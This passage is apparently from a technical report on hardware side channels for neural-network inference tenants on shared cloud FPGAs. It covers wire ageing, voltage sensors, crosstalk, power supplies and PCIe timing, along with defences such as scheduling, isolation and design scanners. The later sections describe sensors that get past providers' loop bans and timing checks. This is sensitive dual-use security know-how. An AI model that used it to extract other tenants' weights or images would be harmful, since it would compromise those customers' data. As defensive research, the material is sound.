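A tenant that runs somebody else's accelerator is at greater risk, because the design might contain a hidden heater that transmits the weights. But this would be very slow. Tian and Szefer estimated that leaking a 128-bit key on Amazon's machines would take 128 FPGAs and 6.6 minutes, and cost $23 at 2018 prices, if the FPGAs sat idle for two minutes between sender and receiver. At that price per bit, leaking a million 8-bit weights would cost about $1.5 million. Leaving an FPGA idle for 10 minutes between tenants therefore makes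 sense for tenants that hold short secrets such as encryption keys, but is hard to justify for inference alone.

### Ageing wires

Transistors age differently depending on the values they hold. In an effect called bias temperature instability, a constant voltage slowly traps charge in a transistor's insulation, which raises the voltage the transistor needs to start conducting and makes it slower. A wire on an FPGA passes through a series of transistors, and a constant 1 wears different ones from a constant 0. A long-held 1 delays falling signals more than rising ones, and a long-held 0 does the reverse. After the value is removed, the transistors partly recover, at a different speed for a 1 than for a 0.

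In *Pentimento*, Drewes, Althoff and colleagues (2023) measured the effect with time-to-digital converters. They first held 64 wires at random values for 200 hours on a new ZCU102 board in an oven at 60°C. The gap between falling and rising delays shifted by 10 to 11 picoseconds on wires with a delay of 10,000 picoseconds, and by 1 to 2 picoseconds on wires with a delay of 1,000. They then inverted every value. Wires that had held a 1 returned to their starting point in 30 to 50 hours, while those that had held a 0 had not fully recovered after 200 hours.

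The effect was weaker on Amazon's F1, probably because the chips were older and their temperature varied. Delays shifted by up to 2 picoseconds on the longest wires and up to 0.2 on the shortest. Both are less than one sensor step, 2.8 picoseconds, so the researchers had to average many readings. To imitate a handover, they let a victim design hold its values for 200 hours without measuring anything, then took over the chip, set all the wires to 0 and measured them once an hour for 25 hours. The delays of wires that had held a 1 immediately began to fall relative to the others. Drewes and colleagues plot the delays as curves that separate by value, but do not report the percentage of bits recovered.

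The attacker needs the same physical chip that the victim gave up and must know exactly where the secret wires ran. Drewes and colleagues argue that both conditions are realistic, because an attacker can rent most of the available machines just before the victim leaves, and ready-made designs have a public layout. Their example is the accelerator generator FINN, where anyone can work out where the weights are.

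How much this threatens an inference tenant depends on the accelerator. Customers' images are safe because they change many times a second. Weights are at risk if the circuit holds each one on its own wire for as long as the model is in service. An accelerator that keeps its weights in memory and streams them through shared multipliers changes the values on the wires at nearly every clock cycle, which should leave little imprint. The experiments recovered test values from wires chosen for the purpose, and nobody has shown that a working network's weights can be recovered this way.

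Drewes and colleagues suggest that providers withhold returned devices for days, weeks or longer. Recovery may take longer than it did in the lab, because the lab wires held the opposite value while they recovered, rather than sitting on a blank chip. Tenants have easier options. A design can invert its stored weights every hour, so that each wire spends about as long at 0 as at 1, and it can keep sensitive wires short. Drewes and colleagues proposed these measures without testing them.

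### How long a slot should be

If a slot lasts T seconds, loading the next design takes r seconds and the chip then rests for c seconds, the share of time in which it does useful work is

T / (T + r + c).

If r is 1 second and c is 60 seconds, which are illustrative values, a one-minute slot gives 60/121, or about 50%, and a one-hour slot gives 3,600/3,661, or 98%. The other rows below use measured or recommended values. Reconfiguration took 3.5 seconds on the Alveo cards and 4.12 seconds on the Catapult servers.

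| Basis for the rest period | r | c | 1-minute slot | 1-hour slot | 1-day slot | 30-day slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 1 s | 60 s | 50% | 98% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| No rest, reconfiguration only | 3.5 s | 0 | 94% | 99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Measured cooling, largest heater | 4.12 s | 180 s | 25% | 95% | 99.8% | >99.9% |
| Recommended cooling | 4.12 s | 10 min | 9% | 86% | 99.3% | >99.9% |
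| Lab recovery of wires that held a 1 | 4.12 s | 50 h | <0.1% | 2% | 32% | 94% |
| 200 h, still too short for wires that held a 0 | 4.12 s | 200 h | <0.1% | 0.5% | 11% | 78% |

Letting a chip cool between tenants is impractical when slots last a few minutes, but adds little delay relative to slots that last a day. Resting the chip until its wires recover from ageing is practical only between tenants who stay for weeks, and the constant values of those tenants leave the deepest imprint. It makes more sense to deal with ageing inside the accelerator.

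The formula assumes that the chip rests after everything else has stopped, but it can also cool while the provider deletes one virtual machine and starts the next. On the Open Cloud Testbed, that work takes 17 minutes and begins with wiping the FPGA, so a 10-minute rest would add no delay. A scheduler that swaps designs within seconds would have to wait for the full rest.

Long slots reduce the share of time lost to reconfiguration but make tenants wait longer. Suppose four tenants take turns in one-minute slots, and each reconfiguration takes 3.5 seconds. A request that arrives just after its tenant's slot has ended waits up to 194 seconds, or 43 minutes if the chip also sits idle for 10 minutes at each handover. With one-hour slots and no idle period, the wait is about three hours. Coyote's 20-millisecond reconfiguration would allow one-second slots, with 98% of the time spent on useful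 work and a wait of about three seconds. That would suit many online services, provided the scheduler cleared only the memory the tenant had used, since wiping the whole card would take longer than the slot.

### Pausing the neighbours

With exclusive windows, several tenants stay loaded on the chip, but whenever one runs sensitive inference, the others' clocks stop. A time-to-digital converter can't record without a clock, so an attacker using one can't take measurements during the window. Because every design stays in place, the scheduler has nothing to save or reload.

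The parts for such a scheme exist, though their designers built them for other purposes. Stojilović and colleagues describe a defence against tenants that crash the board by drawing too much power. It finds the clock region an attack comes from and switches off that clock, all within 20 microseconds on a Stratix 10 chip. *EPOCH* (2025) is closer to what a window requires. It can interrupt a tenant at any clock cycle by gating its clock, so that a shared cloud FPGA can save the tenant's state and give its place to another tenant.

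How much time the neighbours lose depends on how long the sensitive tenant computes. The lesion company needs 20,000 windows of 10 milliseconds a day. Allowing a generous 50 microseconds per window for stopping the clocks, letting the voltage settle and starting again, the neighbours lose 201 seconds a day, or 0.23% of their time. The company hardly waits, and a neighbour's request is delayed by about 10 milliseconds at most. However, if three tenants each run sensitive inference 30% of the time, their windows cannot overlap, and everyone else gets only the remaining 10%. A tenant that computes continuously would stop its neighbours altogether.

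An attacker can still detect a window by comparing its own cycle count with the time on its host computer, which reveals when each inference happened and how long it took. Windows of fixed length at fixed times would hide this, but the neighbours would then stop even when there is nothing to protect. Ring oscillators keep running without a clock, so an attacker could use one to drive a counter and read a single total for the whole window when the clock returns. That total reveals little about individual pixels but might distinguish one network from another. Stopping several large circuits at once also changes the current abruptly, so the provider may have to stagger the stops to keep the voltage swing from causing errors in the protected tenant.

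A provider could shorten the windows by covering only the first layer of the network, which processes the raw pixels. An attacker could then still learn whatever the later layers leak about the weights and the class of the image.

No published scheduler from 2024 to 2026 appears to have been tested against power side channels on inference, with or without windows. Koshiba and colleagues evaluated their scheduler for speed, scaling and recovery from failures, and *EPOCH* is about saving state. The argument for windows is based on how the sensors work, so a provider would have to test windows against its own attacks before selling them as protection.

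### Choosing neighbours

A provider can also let tenants run together only if they trust each other, for instance departments of one company. The voltage channel stays open, but nobody in the group is supposed to exploit it. This adds no delay as long as the group has room on its chips, but it can leave space unused. If 100 tenants each need a quarter of a chip, open sharing fits them on 25 chips, while dedicated devices take 100. If the tenants form trust groups of five, each group fills one chip and a quarter of another, so the provider needs 40 chips and uses 62.5% of their area.

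Even an honest customer may load a sensor without knowing it. Stojilović and colleagues note that cloud FPGA designs depend even more than others on ready-made circuit blocks from third parties, and that such a block could contain a Trojan that attacks neighbouring tenants when a certain input arrives. The provider could strengthen the policy by trusting circuits instead of customers. If every tenant on a chip uses accelerators that the provider has built, and supplies only weights and images, no tenant can add a sensor. Tenants then can't design their own hardware, which is a main reason to rent an FPGA, but a customer who only wants to run a standard network may not mind.

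Open sharing needs no matching and has the highest utilisation. It also gives the attacker the same conditions as the published experiments on digits, layer sizes and photographs, so the provider relies entirely on its other defences.

The lesion company's choice depends largely on how quickly doctors need an answer. If they can wait an hour, the company can collect its photographs and process about 833 of them in one slot each hour. Each slot takes 8.3 seconds plus 3.5 to load the design, which adds up to under five minutes a day, or 0.3% of the device's time. Clearing the whole memory after each slot adds about another minute a day. A 10-minute rest after every slot would raise the total to about 17%, which is a lot of device time to use just to hide how busy the company was. If doctors need answers within seconds, the company can rent a dedicated chip that sits idle nearly all day, or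 share one and rely on defences that work while an attacker is present.

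## Separating tenants on the chip and in the power supply

A cloud provider can already separate tenants on a shared chip by leaving a strip of unused logic between their regions. The strip takes up little of the chip, but it stops only leakage between neighbouring wires. Stopping voltage sensing would require separate power supplies for the tenants inside the chip, which only the chip's manufacturer can build.

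### Long wires and the gaps between regions

An FPGA has long wires that span tens of rows or columns of logic, and a signal travels slightly faster on one of them when the adjacent wire carries a 1 than when it carries a 0. A tenant that times a signal on its own wire can therefore work out what a neighbour's adjacent wire carries. *Leaky Wires* (2016) found this crosstalk on three families of Xilinx FPGAs, wherever on the chip the two wires ran. Fang, Miao and colleagues report in *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (2023) that the eavesdropping circuit recovered 99% of the bits.

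An inference tenant's most exposed wires connect its region to the shell. They carry customers' images, are often long, and may run past other tenants, whereas wires inside the region run only beside the tenant's own wires.

Stojilović and colleagues describe several defences against crosstalk. A moat is an empty strip around a tenant's region that keeps other tenants' wires at a distance, and "drawbridges" carry the tenant's own connections across it at fixed points. Other defences change the software that lays out the wires. One program lays out the sensitive signals first, keeps them off long wires where possible, and otherwise leaves the neighbouring wires empty. Another lets tenants mark their sensitive signals and limit the use of the wires beside them. An inference tenant would mark the wires that carry images in and results out.

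A provider can also put an encrypting wrapper around each region, so that the wires outside carry only encrypted data. This increases the latency of data transfers by 80% and the area of the region by 20%. The delay hardly matters for inference. If a photograph takes 50 microseconds to arrive without the wrapper, it takes 90 with it, but the network then computes for 10 milliseconds. The extra area matters more, because a provider that could fit its tenants on 100 full chips would now need 120.

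None of these defences affects the power supply. The metal grid that delivers current runs across a moat, and the accelerator has to decrypt an image before computing on it. The design tools that keep tenants apart also protect them only at the digital level, according to Tahoori's slides *Secure sharing of FPGAs in the Cloud* (about 2021). In an experiment described in the slides, fewer than 1,000 traces from a sensor in one user's region were enough to recover another user's encryption key.

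That result is also a problem for the wrapper, whose encryption key is another secret on the same power supply. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 bytes, or 9,408 blocks of the AES cipher, so even a fresh key for every photograph would encrypt thousands of blocks. The attack can be slower. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, describes one on another FPGA that recovered about half of the key from up to 100,000 traces, collected in under three hours. The attacker must also know the cipher's input or output, but crosstalk on the outside wires could reveal it. The wrapper's cipher would therefore need its own protection against power analysis.

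### What distance does to a voltage sensor

A voltage drop is deepest near the circuit that causes it and fades with distance. In an analysis of AES that Stojilović and colleagues cite, the number of traces an attacker needed to extract the key varied more than a hundredfold depending on how the two tenants' circuits were placed and wired.

If separation makes the voltage signal k times weaker and leaves the noise unchanged, the signal's variance and the signal-to-noise ratio both fall by a factor of k². The attacker then needs k² times as many traces to get the same result by averaging, so a hundredfold increase in traces corresponds to a signal that is only ten times weaker.

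Good placement needs no extra hardware and can protect a victim as well as many purpose-built countermeasures. Placing the victim in a sensitive part of the chip can remove nearly all the benefit of such a countermeasure. Stojilović and colleagues add that the best positions differ between individual chips, so the provider would have to tune the layout for each board. To do this, it could load a test accelerator into one region and its own sensors into the others, then repeat this for every pair of regions. Since attackers choose where in their own region to put a sensor, the provider should rate each region by its most sensitive spot.

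Distance is also hard to provide on a busy chip. When every region is occupied, each tenant has a neighbor, and leaving one region in four empty as a buffer costs a quarter of the sales. Even when the victim and the sensor were on different dies (slices of silicon) of an Amazon F1 chip, the digit attack by Moini and colleagues still worked, though less well.

### Separate dies in one package

A cloud provider can separate tenants by giving each its own die, but the dies sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer that carries signals between them and delivers their power. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) points out that dies on the chips used by Amazon and Huawei therefore still share a power supply.

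In *Reading Between the Dies* (2019), Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer tested whether a signal could cross from one die to another in the same FPGA. They used five three-die FPGAs of the same model, one on a local board, two at Amazon and two at Huawei. On one die, thousands of ring oscillators switched on and off together to send bits. On another, 25 ring oscillators measured the voltage over periods of 0.4 to 1 microsecond. With the transmitter on or off for a whole period, the Amazon chips carried 488 kilobits per second and the local board 1.17 megabits per second, with over 99.9% of bits correct. Switching on different numbers of oscillators to send several bits at once raised the local board's speed to 4.6 megabits per second, with 97.6% accuracy. The transmitter slowed the receiving oscillators less when there was a die in between, but the effect was still easy to measure. By comparison,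 *Security of Cloud FPGAs* reports 8 megabits per second for an earlier voltage channel.

This was a covert channel, so the sender made as much electrical noise as it could. With 500 oscillators in each of the sender's groups, the receiver read nearly every bit correctly. Accuracy was still over 97% with 250 oscillators per group, but fell to a little over 75% with 100. The data-dependent part of an accelerator's current may be much weaker than any of these signals. The digits recovered across dies on F1 show that it can still be strong enough for an attack, at least with thousands of repetitions.

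Moats and routing rules would not have helped here, because Giechaskiel and colleagues placed no constraints on the wiring and used placement only to study the effect of distance. Allocating whole dies is also difficult in practice, because the providers' shells occupied parts of two of the three dies. If a provider keeps one die for the shell, it can sell at most the other two, however small its customers' designs are.

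### Separate supplies inside the chip

How well an electrical barrier works depends on how fast the voltage changes. If the lesion company's accelerator takes 10 milliseconds to run the 18 main layers of ResNet-18, it starts a new layer about 1,800 times a second. These slow changes reveal the layer sizes. Values inside a layer can change at every tick of the 200-megahertz clock, and these fast changes can reveal the image. The frequencies in this table are rules of thumb, and real boards vary widely.

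| Barrier | Voltage changes it mainly blocks | Available to a provider now | Who has to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capacitors on the board | About 100 kHz to tens of MHz | Yes, on a custom board | Provider |
| More capacitance in the package or on the die | Tens of MHz and above | No | FPGA maker |
| A separate supply rail for each region or die | Nearly all above about 100 kHz | No | FPGA maker, with extra regulators on the board |
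| An on-chip regulator for each region | Slow and very fast ones, with a weak spot in between | No | FPGA maker |
| A separate board for each tenant | Nearly all above about 100 kHz | Yes | Provider |

If a circuit draws an extra current I for a time t, and a capacitor with capacitance C supplies all of it, the voltage drops by I·t/C. Doubling the capacitance halves the drop, so the attacker needs four times as many traces. Capacitors on the board react too slowly to smooth out single clock cycles, because their current has to pass through the inductance of the package. No practical capacitor can supply the extra current for a whole neural network layer. An extra 2 amperes for half a millisecond would lower the voltage on even a large 1-millifarad capacitor by 1 volt, so the regulator has to supply that current, and the change stays visible to the attacker.

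With separate supply rails, each region has its own power grid, pins and regulator. The victim's current no longer flows through metal that also feeds the attacker, which removes the main path for fast changes. The regulators still share an input, often at 12 volts. A typical board regulator follows changes in load up to roughly 100 kHz and passes them back to that input, so slow changes could still reach the attacker, though much weakened.

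The drawback of separate power islands is that they divide up the metal and capacitors that all regions now share. If a chip has four equal islands, a surge in one can draw on only a quarter of these resources. In the worst case, the 3-millivolt sag from the earlier example becomes 12 millivolts, which slows the tenant's own logic by about 1.6% instead of 0.4%. Islands of fixed size also waste space, because a tenant that needs 30% of the chip has to take two islands, or half the chip.

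An on-chip regulator for each region would be more compact, because all the regulators could share the same incoming grid. Slow changes in the victim's power draw would still affect that grid's voltage, but the attacker's regulator would even them out before they reached the attacker's sensor. The victim's own capacitors would absorb most of the very fast changes. Isolation would be weakest near the frequency at which the regulators stop keeping up, perhaps between 1 and 100 MHz for on-chip designs. Some accelerators have clocks in that range, so the FPGA maker would have to measure how much of the signal gets through. A simple linear regulator that lowers 0.95 volts to 0.85 would also waste at least 0.10/0.95, or about 10.5%, of the power it takes in.

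Even good attenuation may not protect a secret that stays the same for months. If the regulators make the voltage signal 100 times smaller, the attacker needs 10,000 times as many traces. That should protect a photograph that is processed only once from an attack that only just worked before. But the attack on layer sizes by Tian and colleagues averaged 50 traces for each group of instructions. It would now need 500,000, which the lesion company's accelerator produces in 25 days.

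No FPGA on the market appears to give each tenant its own supply rail or regulator. Stojilović and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the supply inside an FPGA is not electrically isolated, and listed isolation only as a direction for research. *Reading Between the Dies* called for an independent supply for each die but did not implement this, and expected heavy penalties in performance and energy. Some research designs save power by letting each part of an FPGA use one of several supply voltages, but this does not isolate tenants, because parts using the same voltage still share a rail.

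Separate supplies seem feasible, since manufacturers already build multicore processors that typically have an isolated power island for each core. But a core is a fixed block, whereas an FPGA's regions change size and wires cross its fabric everywhere. Stojilović and colleagues also cite work on distributed on-chip regulators that vary which of their converters are active, which makes the current drawn from outside follow the circuit's activity less closely. These analogies are encouraging, but an attacker on a shared FPGA sits behind its own regulator, and only tests with such an attacker could show how many more traces it would need.

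The need for separation is likely to grow, because newer chips have thinner, more closely packed wires. This raises the wires' resistance and capacitance and, according to Stojilović and colleagues, makes the leak stronger. Separate supplies might still leave other paths open. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) simulated an attack between dies in one package through electromagnetic coupling, and found that the signals picked up by a neighbouring die were correlated with the victim's activity. The attacking die was a radio or similar communication chip with an antenna and a converter for analogue signals, and the victim was a tiny cipher circuit. A tenant with only ordinary FPGA logic has no such antenna, so this attack is more of a concern for future packages that mix chip types than for FPGAs rented today.

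### Boards that share a power supply unit

Putting tenants on separate boards gives each of them its own regulators and capacitors, but the boards usually still share a power supply unit, which converts mains electricity to 12 volts for the whole server. *C3APSULe* (Giechaskiel, Rasmussen and Szefer, 2020) showed that this shared unit is enough for a slow covert channel. A sending FPGA switched its ring oscillators on and off, and a receiver on another board measured the effect. The receiver had to run its own power-hungry circuits, which strained its regulator and made outside changes easier to detect.

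The faster of two board types received 6.1 bits per second with over 90% accuracy. The receiver also picked up signals from heavy work on the host's processor or graphics card, mostly at lower speeds, with accuracies between 70% and 100% depending on the board and the power supply. The supply unit rated for 1,300 watts generally leaked more than the one rated for 850 watts.

A channel this slow poses little risk to an inference tenant on a separate board. At 6.1 bits per second, each reading averaged the voltage over about 82 milliseconds, during which the lesion company's accelerator processes eight photographs. The neighbour might learn that the accelerator is busy, but could not come close to recovering the pixels. The experiment also took place in a laboratory, and in 2022 nobody had yet shown such a channel in a commercial cloud.

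To close the channel between boards that share a power supply unit, a provider can give each board its own. Any leak would then have to travel through two converters and the mains line between them. Giechaskiel and colleagues also suggest better isolation inside a shared unit, regulators that respond faster to sudden changes, and more filters and capacitors on the boards. A provider that designs its own hardware could make all of these changes, though they would raise the price of every server.

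### Traffic on the link to the host

Separate boards in one server also share PCIe, the link that carries data between the host computer and its cards. If one tenant fills the link, the others' transfers slow down. A neighbour can measure this slowdown by timing its own transfers. This requires no voltage sensor, so the provider's checks for sensors do not stop it.

This channel works on FPGAs that a cloud already rents out. *Cross-VM Covert- and Side-Channel Attacks in Cloud FPGAs* (Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer, 2022) reports sending 20 kilobits per second between separate virtual machines on Amazon F1 with 99% accuracy, over 3,000 times as fast as the channel through the power supply unit. Each F1 server held eight FPGAs, four attached to each of its two processors, and any two attached to the same processor could communicate. Speeds varied with the position of the cards and with the operating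 system. A tenant could also use the channel without a neighbour's cooperation, to detect when another virtual machine started up and to infer the resolution and data rate of the video that a commercial FPGA design was processing.

Fang and colleagues used the same effect between circuits on one FPGA. Most power attacks assume that the attacker already knows which accelerator a neighbour is running, so they tested whether an attacker could identify it. Their measuring circuit ran beside eight accelerators on Intel's research cloud, including ones for matrix multiplication and convolution, the main operations in image networks. A classifier trained on 50 traces of each accelerator identified the correct one 88% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With adjusted settings, accuracy on six of the accelerators exceeded 90%.

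In a harder test, the classifier looked for one accelerator among others, some of which it had never seen. It was right at least about 80% of the time when half the traces came from unfamiliar accelerators. However, if all eight accelerators appeared equally often in the test, a classifier that always answered "not the target" would be right 87.5% of the time. The eight sample programs also differ more from one another than two image networks on the same accelerator would. The results therefore support identifying a type of circuit, but not a particular trained network.

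PCIe timing reveals when data move and how much, but not the contents, so the main risk for the lesion company is that a competitor counts its photographs. At 100 photographs a second, its images average about 15 megabytes per second, or 0.5% of the roughly 3,000 that an FPGA on F1 could transfer when its neighbours were quiet. But at full speed each photograph arrives in a burst of about 50 microseconds, which is about how long the fastest covert channel took to send one bit. A competitor may therefore be able to count the bursts, although nobody has tried this with an inference tenant.

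Fang and colleagues propose several remedies but tested none of them. The shell or the driver could add random delays and bursts, and tenants could insert meaningless transfers. Fang and colleagues also suggest that the provider scatter tenants across its chips, so that an attacker is less likely to land beside its target. However, scattering could help an attacker who rents many regions. If each chip has four regions, an attacker's ten regions would occupy only three chips when packed together, but could reach tenants on ten chips when scattered.

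Renting the whole server removes other tenants from the PCIe link. On F1 this meant renting the instance with all eight FPGAs, and the lesion company would use less than 0.03% of the computing time it paid for. A cheaper option is for the provider to reserve a fixed share of the link for each tenant and never let others use it, even when it is idle. One tenant's traffic then no longer slows another's, but no tenant can use the link's full speed, even when the others are idle. The lesion company could manage with a very small share.

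The company could also hide its workload without the provider's help by sending one image every 10 milliseconds all day, using a dummy whenever it had no real photograph to send. This would use only the same 0.5% of the link. But if the accelerator ignored the dummies, another tenant on the same chip could still tell them from real photographs by the supply voltage, so the company would have to pay for the power to process the dummies too.

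## Checking tenant designs and restricting sensors

If tenants share a power supply inside the chip, the provider can still try to keep voltage sensors out of their designs. It can scan each design before loading it and reject circuits that could act as sensors. It can also withhold features that sensors rely on, such as finely adjustable clocks or the chip's own voltage monitor. Scanning takes seconds or minutes and doesn't slow any tenant's computation, but researchers keep building sensors that pass the known checks.

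### How Amazon admits a design

A customer of Amazon's F2 service starts by turning source code into a netlist, which lists the design's components and the connections between them. Software then chooses a position on the chip for every component and a route for every wire. This takes 30 to 90 minutes for the examples that AWS supplies. The customer uploads the result, called a design checkpoint, and Amazon generates the bitstream from it, which can take hours for a large design, according to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*.

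Amazon does not generate a bitstream for a design that breaks the rules in AWS's list of error messages for F2. One rule bans 15 built-in components, including the ports that load configurations, the port that gives the chip's serial number, and the system monitor, which measures voltage and temperature. Another rule bans combinational loops. Intel's *LNT-30011*, a design rule for its own FPGAs, defines such a loop as logic that drives itself with no register (one or more flip-flops) in between. The simplest ring oscillators are combinational loops.

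Intel warns that loops make a circuit unstable and unreliable, and AWS bans the 15 components to keep its platform stable. Neither company's reason concerns side channels. The ban on reading serial numbers still makes the attack on ageing wires harder, because the attacker needs the same chip the victim gave up, but it doesn't prevent the attack. In *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures*, La, Pham and colleagues (2021) recognised individual chips on Amazon's older F1 service by the speeds of their oscillators, which differ slightly from chip to chip.

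Amazon also protects F1 by controlling the bitstream. Someone who edits a bitstream by hand can create short circuits, which the chip maker's software never produces. La and colleagues could not attack F1 this way because customers cannot load their own bitstreams. Customers also cannot obtain the bitstreams Amazon makes, according to *aws afi generated by f1 instance*, an answer on Amazon's support forum.

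The loop ban was much weaker. In 2021, only three of the more than 5,000 design rules in the chip maker's software checked for combinational loops. La and colleagues found that one of the three, which was described as catching any loop, missed several kinds. They list nine power-wasting circuits that Amazon accepted on F1, six of them suitable as sensors. They also published extra rules that catch every oscillator they had tested on F1. For F2, Amazon's only example of a refused loop is an error message from one of the original three rules. It is unclear whether Amazon now catches the other kinds.

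### Searching a circuit for loops

A provider that wants stricter checks can write its own scanner. A scanner that receives only a bitstream must first convert it back into a netlist. Gnad, Rapp and colleagues built an early scanner of this kind in about 2018, described in *Checking for Electrical Level Security Threats in Bitstreams for Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. They used a small Lattice FPGA because other researchers had already decoded its bitstream format.

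The scanner treats the netlist as a graph in which components are points and wires are arrows between them. It leaves out the registers, then looks for groups of components where following the arrows leads from any member to every other. If A drives B, B drives C and C drives A, the three form such a group, and a signal can circulate through them without waiting for the clock. If a register sits between C and A, the signal has to wait there for the next clock tick, and the scanner finds no loop. A counter that repeatedly adds 1 to its own value therefore passes, because a register holds the value between ticks.

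Gnad and colleagues also examine what each loop connects to. Many loops with a common control signal suggest a circuit meant to disturb the power supply, so a provider can limit how many are allowed. A loop whose output feeds other logic may be a sensor, and a single one is enough to flag the design.

FPGADefender, the scanner that La and colleagues extended, searches for loops on FPGAs of the size used in clouds. It uses Tarjan's algorithm, which finds all the groups in one pass over the graph, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of components and wires. It also follows loops through types of component that the chip maker's rules overlook. Other checks look for:

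- wires that drive unusually many components,
- forbidden components,
- wires close enough to another tenant's to pick up crosstalk,
- short circuits,
- logic that could waste a great deal of power.

Each check gives the design a score, and the provider sets the highest score it will accept. The version by La and colleagues took 90 seconds on a design that filled an F1 chip, which an earlier version had not finished checking after 30 hours.

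### Checking the timing

A time-to-digital converter contains no loop, so a provider has to recognise it by its timing. For every path between two registers, design software calculates the slack,

slack = T − d,

where T is the clock period and d the longest time the signal can take. (The full calculation includes some small corrections.) In a sound design no slack is negative, because every signal arrives before the next tick. A time-to-digital converter has to catch a signal that is still on its way. At 250 MHz the clock period is 4 nanoseconds, so a path that takes 4.3 nanoseconds has a slack of −0.3 and fails the check.

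The timing check also separates sensors from ordinary circuits in practice. Design software calculates delays for a slow chip in unfavourable conditions, so a path that passes usually finishes early on a real chip. A change of a few millivolts in the supply voltage then doesn't alter the path's result, so the result reveals nothing about other tenants.

Tenants can exempt paths from timing analysis, and an attacker could use an exemption to hide a sensor. The exemptions don't affect the scanner by Gnad and colleagues, because it works from the bitstream, which doesn't contain them. In their test, the path with the worst timing ended in the sensor, both in the original design and in the one rebuilt from the bitstream. But honest designers also need exemptions, for instance where a signal passes between parts of a circuit with different clocks, and Gnad and colleagues expect false alarms there.

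Amazon does not require F2 designs to meet timing. If a design fails, AWS's software warns the customer to use it only for testing, but still packages it for submission. This is reasonable while each customer has a whole chip, because a design that miscalculates harms only its owner. On a shared chip, the same policy would let tenants load the fastest voltage sensors.

A strict timing rule would slow some inference tenants. La and colleagues cite an experiment in which an inference accelerator ran up to 40% faster than its rated clock speed without a substantial loss of accuracy. A design run this way fails the timing check, just as a sensor does.

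The check also depends on knowing which clocks a design will use. F2 supplies clocks of 250 and 100 MHz, but customers can generate others, and their software can change the frequencies while the design is running. A path that takes 5 nanoseconds is safe at 150 MHz, where the period is 6.7 nanoseconds, but too slow at 250 MHz, where the period is 4 nanoseconds. The provider therefore has to test every path at the highest frequency the design could ever select, or prevent customers from choosing the frequency.

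### Learning from examples

Hand-written rules catch only what somebody has thought of. Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *MaliGNNoma*, instead trained a graph neural network, which takes a netlist's components and connections as its input. Each point in the graph starts with a list of numbers h that records only its type, one of 37. The network then repeatedly updates the numbers of each point v with those of its neighbours u:

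h_v ← MLP(h_v + Σ h_u),

where MLP is a small trained network. After two rounds, the numbers describe each component's surroundings up to two connections away. The program adds them up over the whole design, and a final network turns the totals into a verdict.

Alrahis and colleagues collected 68 malicious and 47 harmless netlists and tested each with a network trained on the others. The network missed one malicious netlist and wrongly flagged one harmless netlist. Adding a third round of updates cut the accuracy to 77%, because components become hard to tell apart when they combine information from too many neighbours.

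| Scanner | Test designs | Malicious designs missed | Harmless designs flagged | Time per design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnad and colleagues, about 2018 | One design with two known attacks | None | Not measured | About 2 minutes |
| La and colleagues, 2021 | Their own attack circuits | None | Not measured | 40 to 90 seconds |
| Alrahis and colleagues, 2024 | 115 netlists | 1 of 68 (1.5%) | 1 of 47 (2.1%) | 0.05 seconds, after training |

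The measured error rates are probably lower than they would be in a real service. The 68 malicious netlists are variants of six kinds of attack, and 21 of them use the same kind of ring oscillator, so the network had nearly always trained on designs very similar to the one it was classifying. A new kind of attack would be harder to detect. The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. With one false alarm in 47, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 0.1% to about 11%.

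Even a 2.1% false-positive rate is high when nearly all customers are honest. Suppose a provider checks 2,000 designs a year, of which two are malicious. It would flag about 43 honest designs and probably both malicious ones, so only one in 22 flagged designs would be malicious. The provider would do better to have an engineer review flagged designs than to refuse them outright. MaliGNNoma helps with this review by highlighting the part of the circuit that led to its classification, and for 70% of the designs that part alone was enough to reproduce the result.

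Alrahis and colleagues also compare their classifier with five earlier scanners, whose estimated scores on the same netlists range from 66.9% (FPGADefender) to 86.1%. The earlier tools were not available, so the researchers assumed that each would catch every attack of the types it was meant for and none of the rest.

The larger limitation for inference tenants is that all the malicious designs were built to cause errors in a neighbour's circuit. Alrahis and colleagues leave out side-channel attacks and suggest timing analysis for those. Their network might flag a sensor made of ring oscillators, since it can detect even a single ring oscillator. But its input contains no delays, clock frequencies or positions, so it is unlikely to recognise a sensor built from ordinary components with unusual timing. None of the three scanners has a published detection rate for a varied set of voltage sensors.

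### Sensors that pass the checks

The oscillators that La and colleagues loaded onto F1 got past the chip maker's ban on combinational loops because the signal passed through components that the rules did not cover. They propose searching for loops through every type of component and banning all oscillators. They consider this feasible because an FPGA has a limited number of component types.

In 2021 they also considered oscillators the main threat, and wrote that nearly all remote attacks that extract information from FPGAs used them. This is no longer true, since the image attacks on inference described earlier mostly used time-to-digital converters. The checks listed for FPGADefender do not include one for timing violations.

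Structural searches fail against sensors that look like useful circuits. La and colleagues note that even an adder can measure the chip's speed if the adder runs faster than its rating. In *Stealthy Logic Misuse for Power Analysis Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (2021), Gnad, Meyers and colleagues recovered an encryption key with a harmless-looking circuit and concluded that checking a design's structure is not a universal solution.

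*LeakyDSP* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents a sensor built from DSP blocks, the ready-made units that multiply and add. The sensor has no combinational loop, so Amazon's ban on such loops does not cover it. It also complies with a proposed placement rule that would deny tenants the long vertical strips of logic in which time-to-digital converters normally sit. Earlier scanners focused mainly on general-purpose logic rather than DSP blocks. At least four other sensors published between 2022 and 2024 also get past such rules.

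An attacker loses little by using the DSP sensor instead of the usual time-to-digital converter. On a small development board with a cipher running at 20 MHz, Zhang and colleagues recovered the full key with 25,000 to 58,000 traces from the DSP sensor, depending on where they placed it. The time-to-digital converter needed 51,000 in the one position they tried. With the cipher at 100 MHz, the DSP sensor needed 78,000. They did not test the DSP sensor on a neural network, but since it performs about as well as the converter on a cipher, it probably would on an accelerator too.

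Inference depends on DSP blocks, so a provider can't ban them. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead requiring either that DSP blocks receive their inputs in step with the clock or that every design using them pass a timing check. They warn that both rules reduce flexibility for honest tenants, and that programmable clocks can defeat the timing check.

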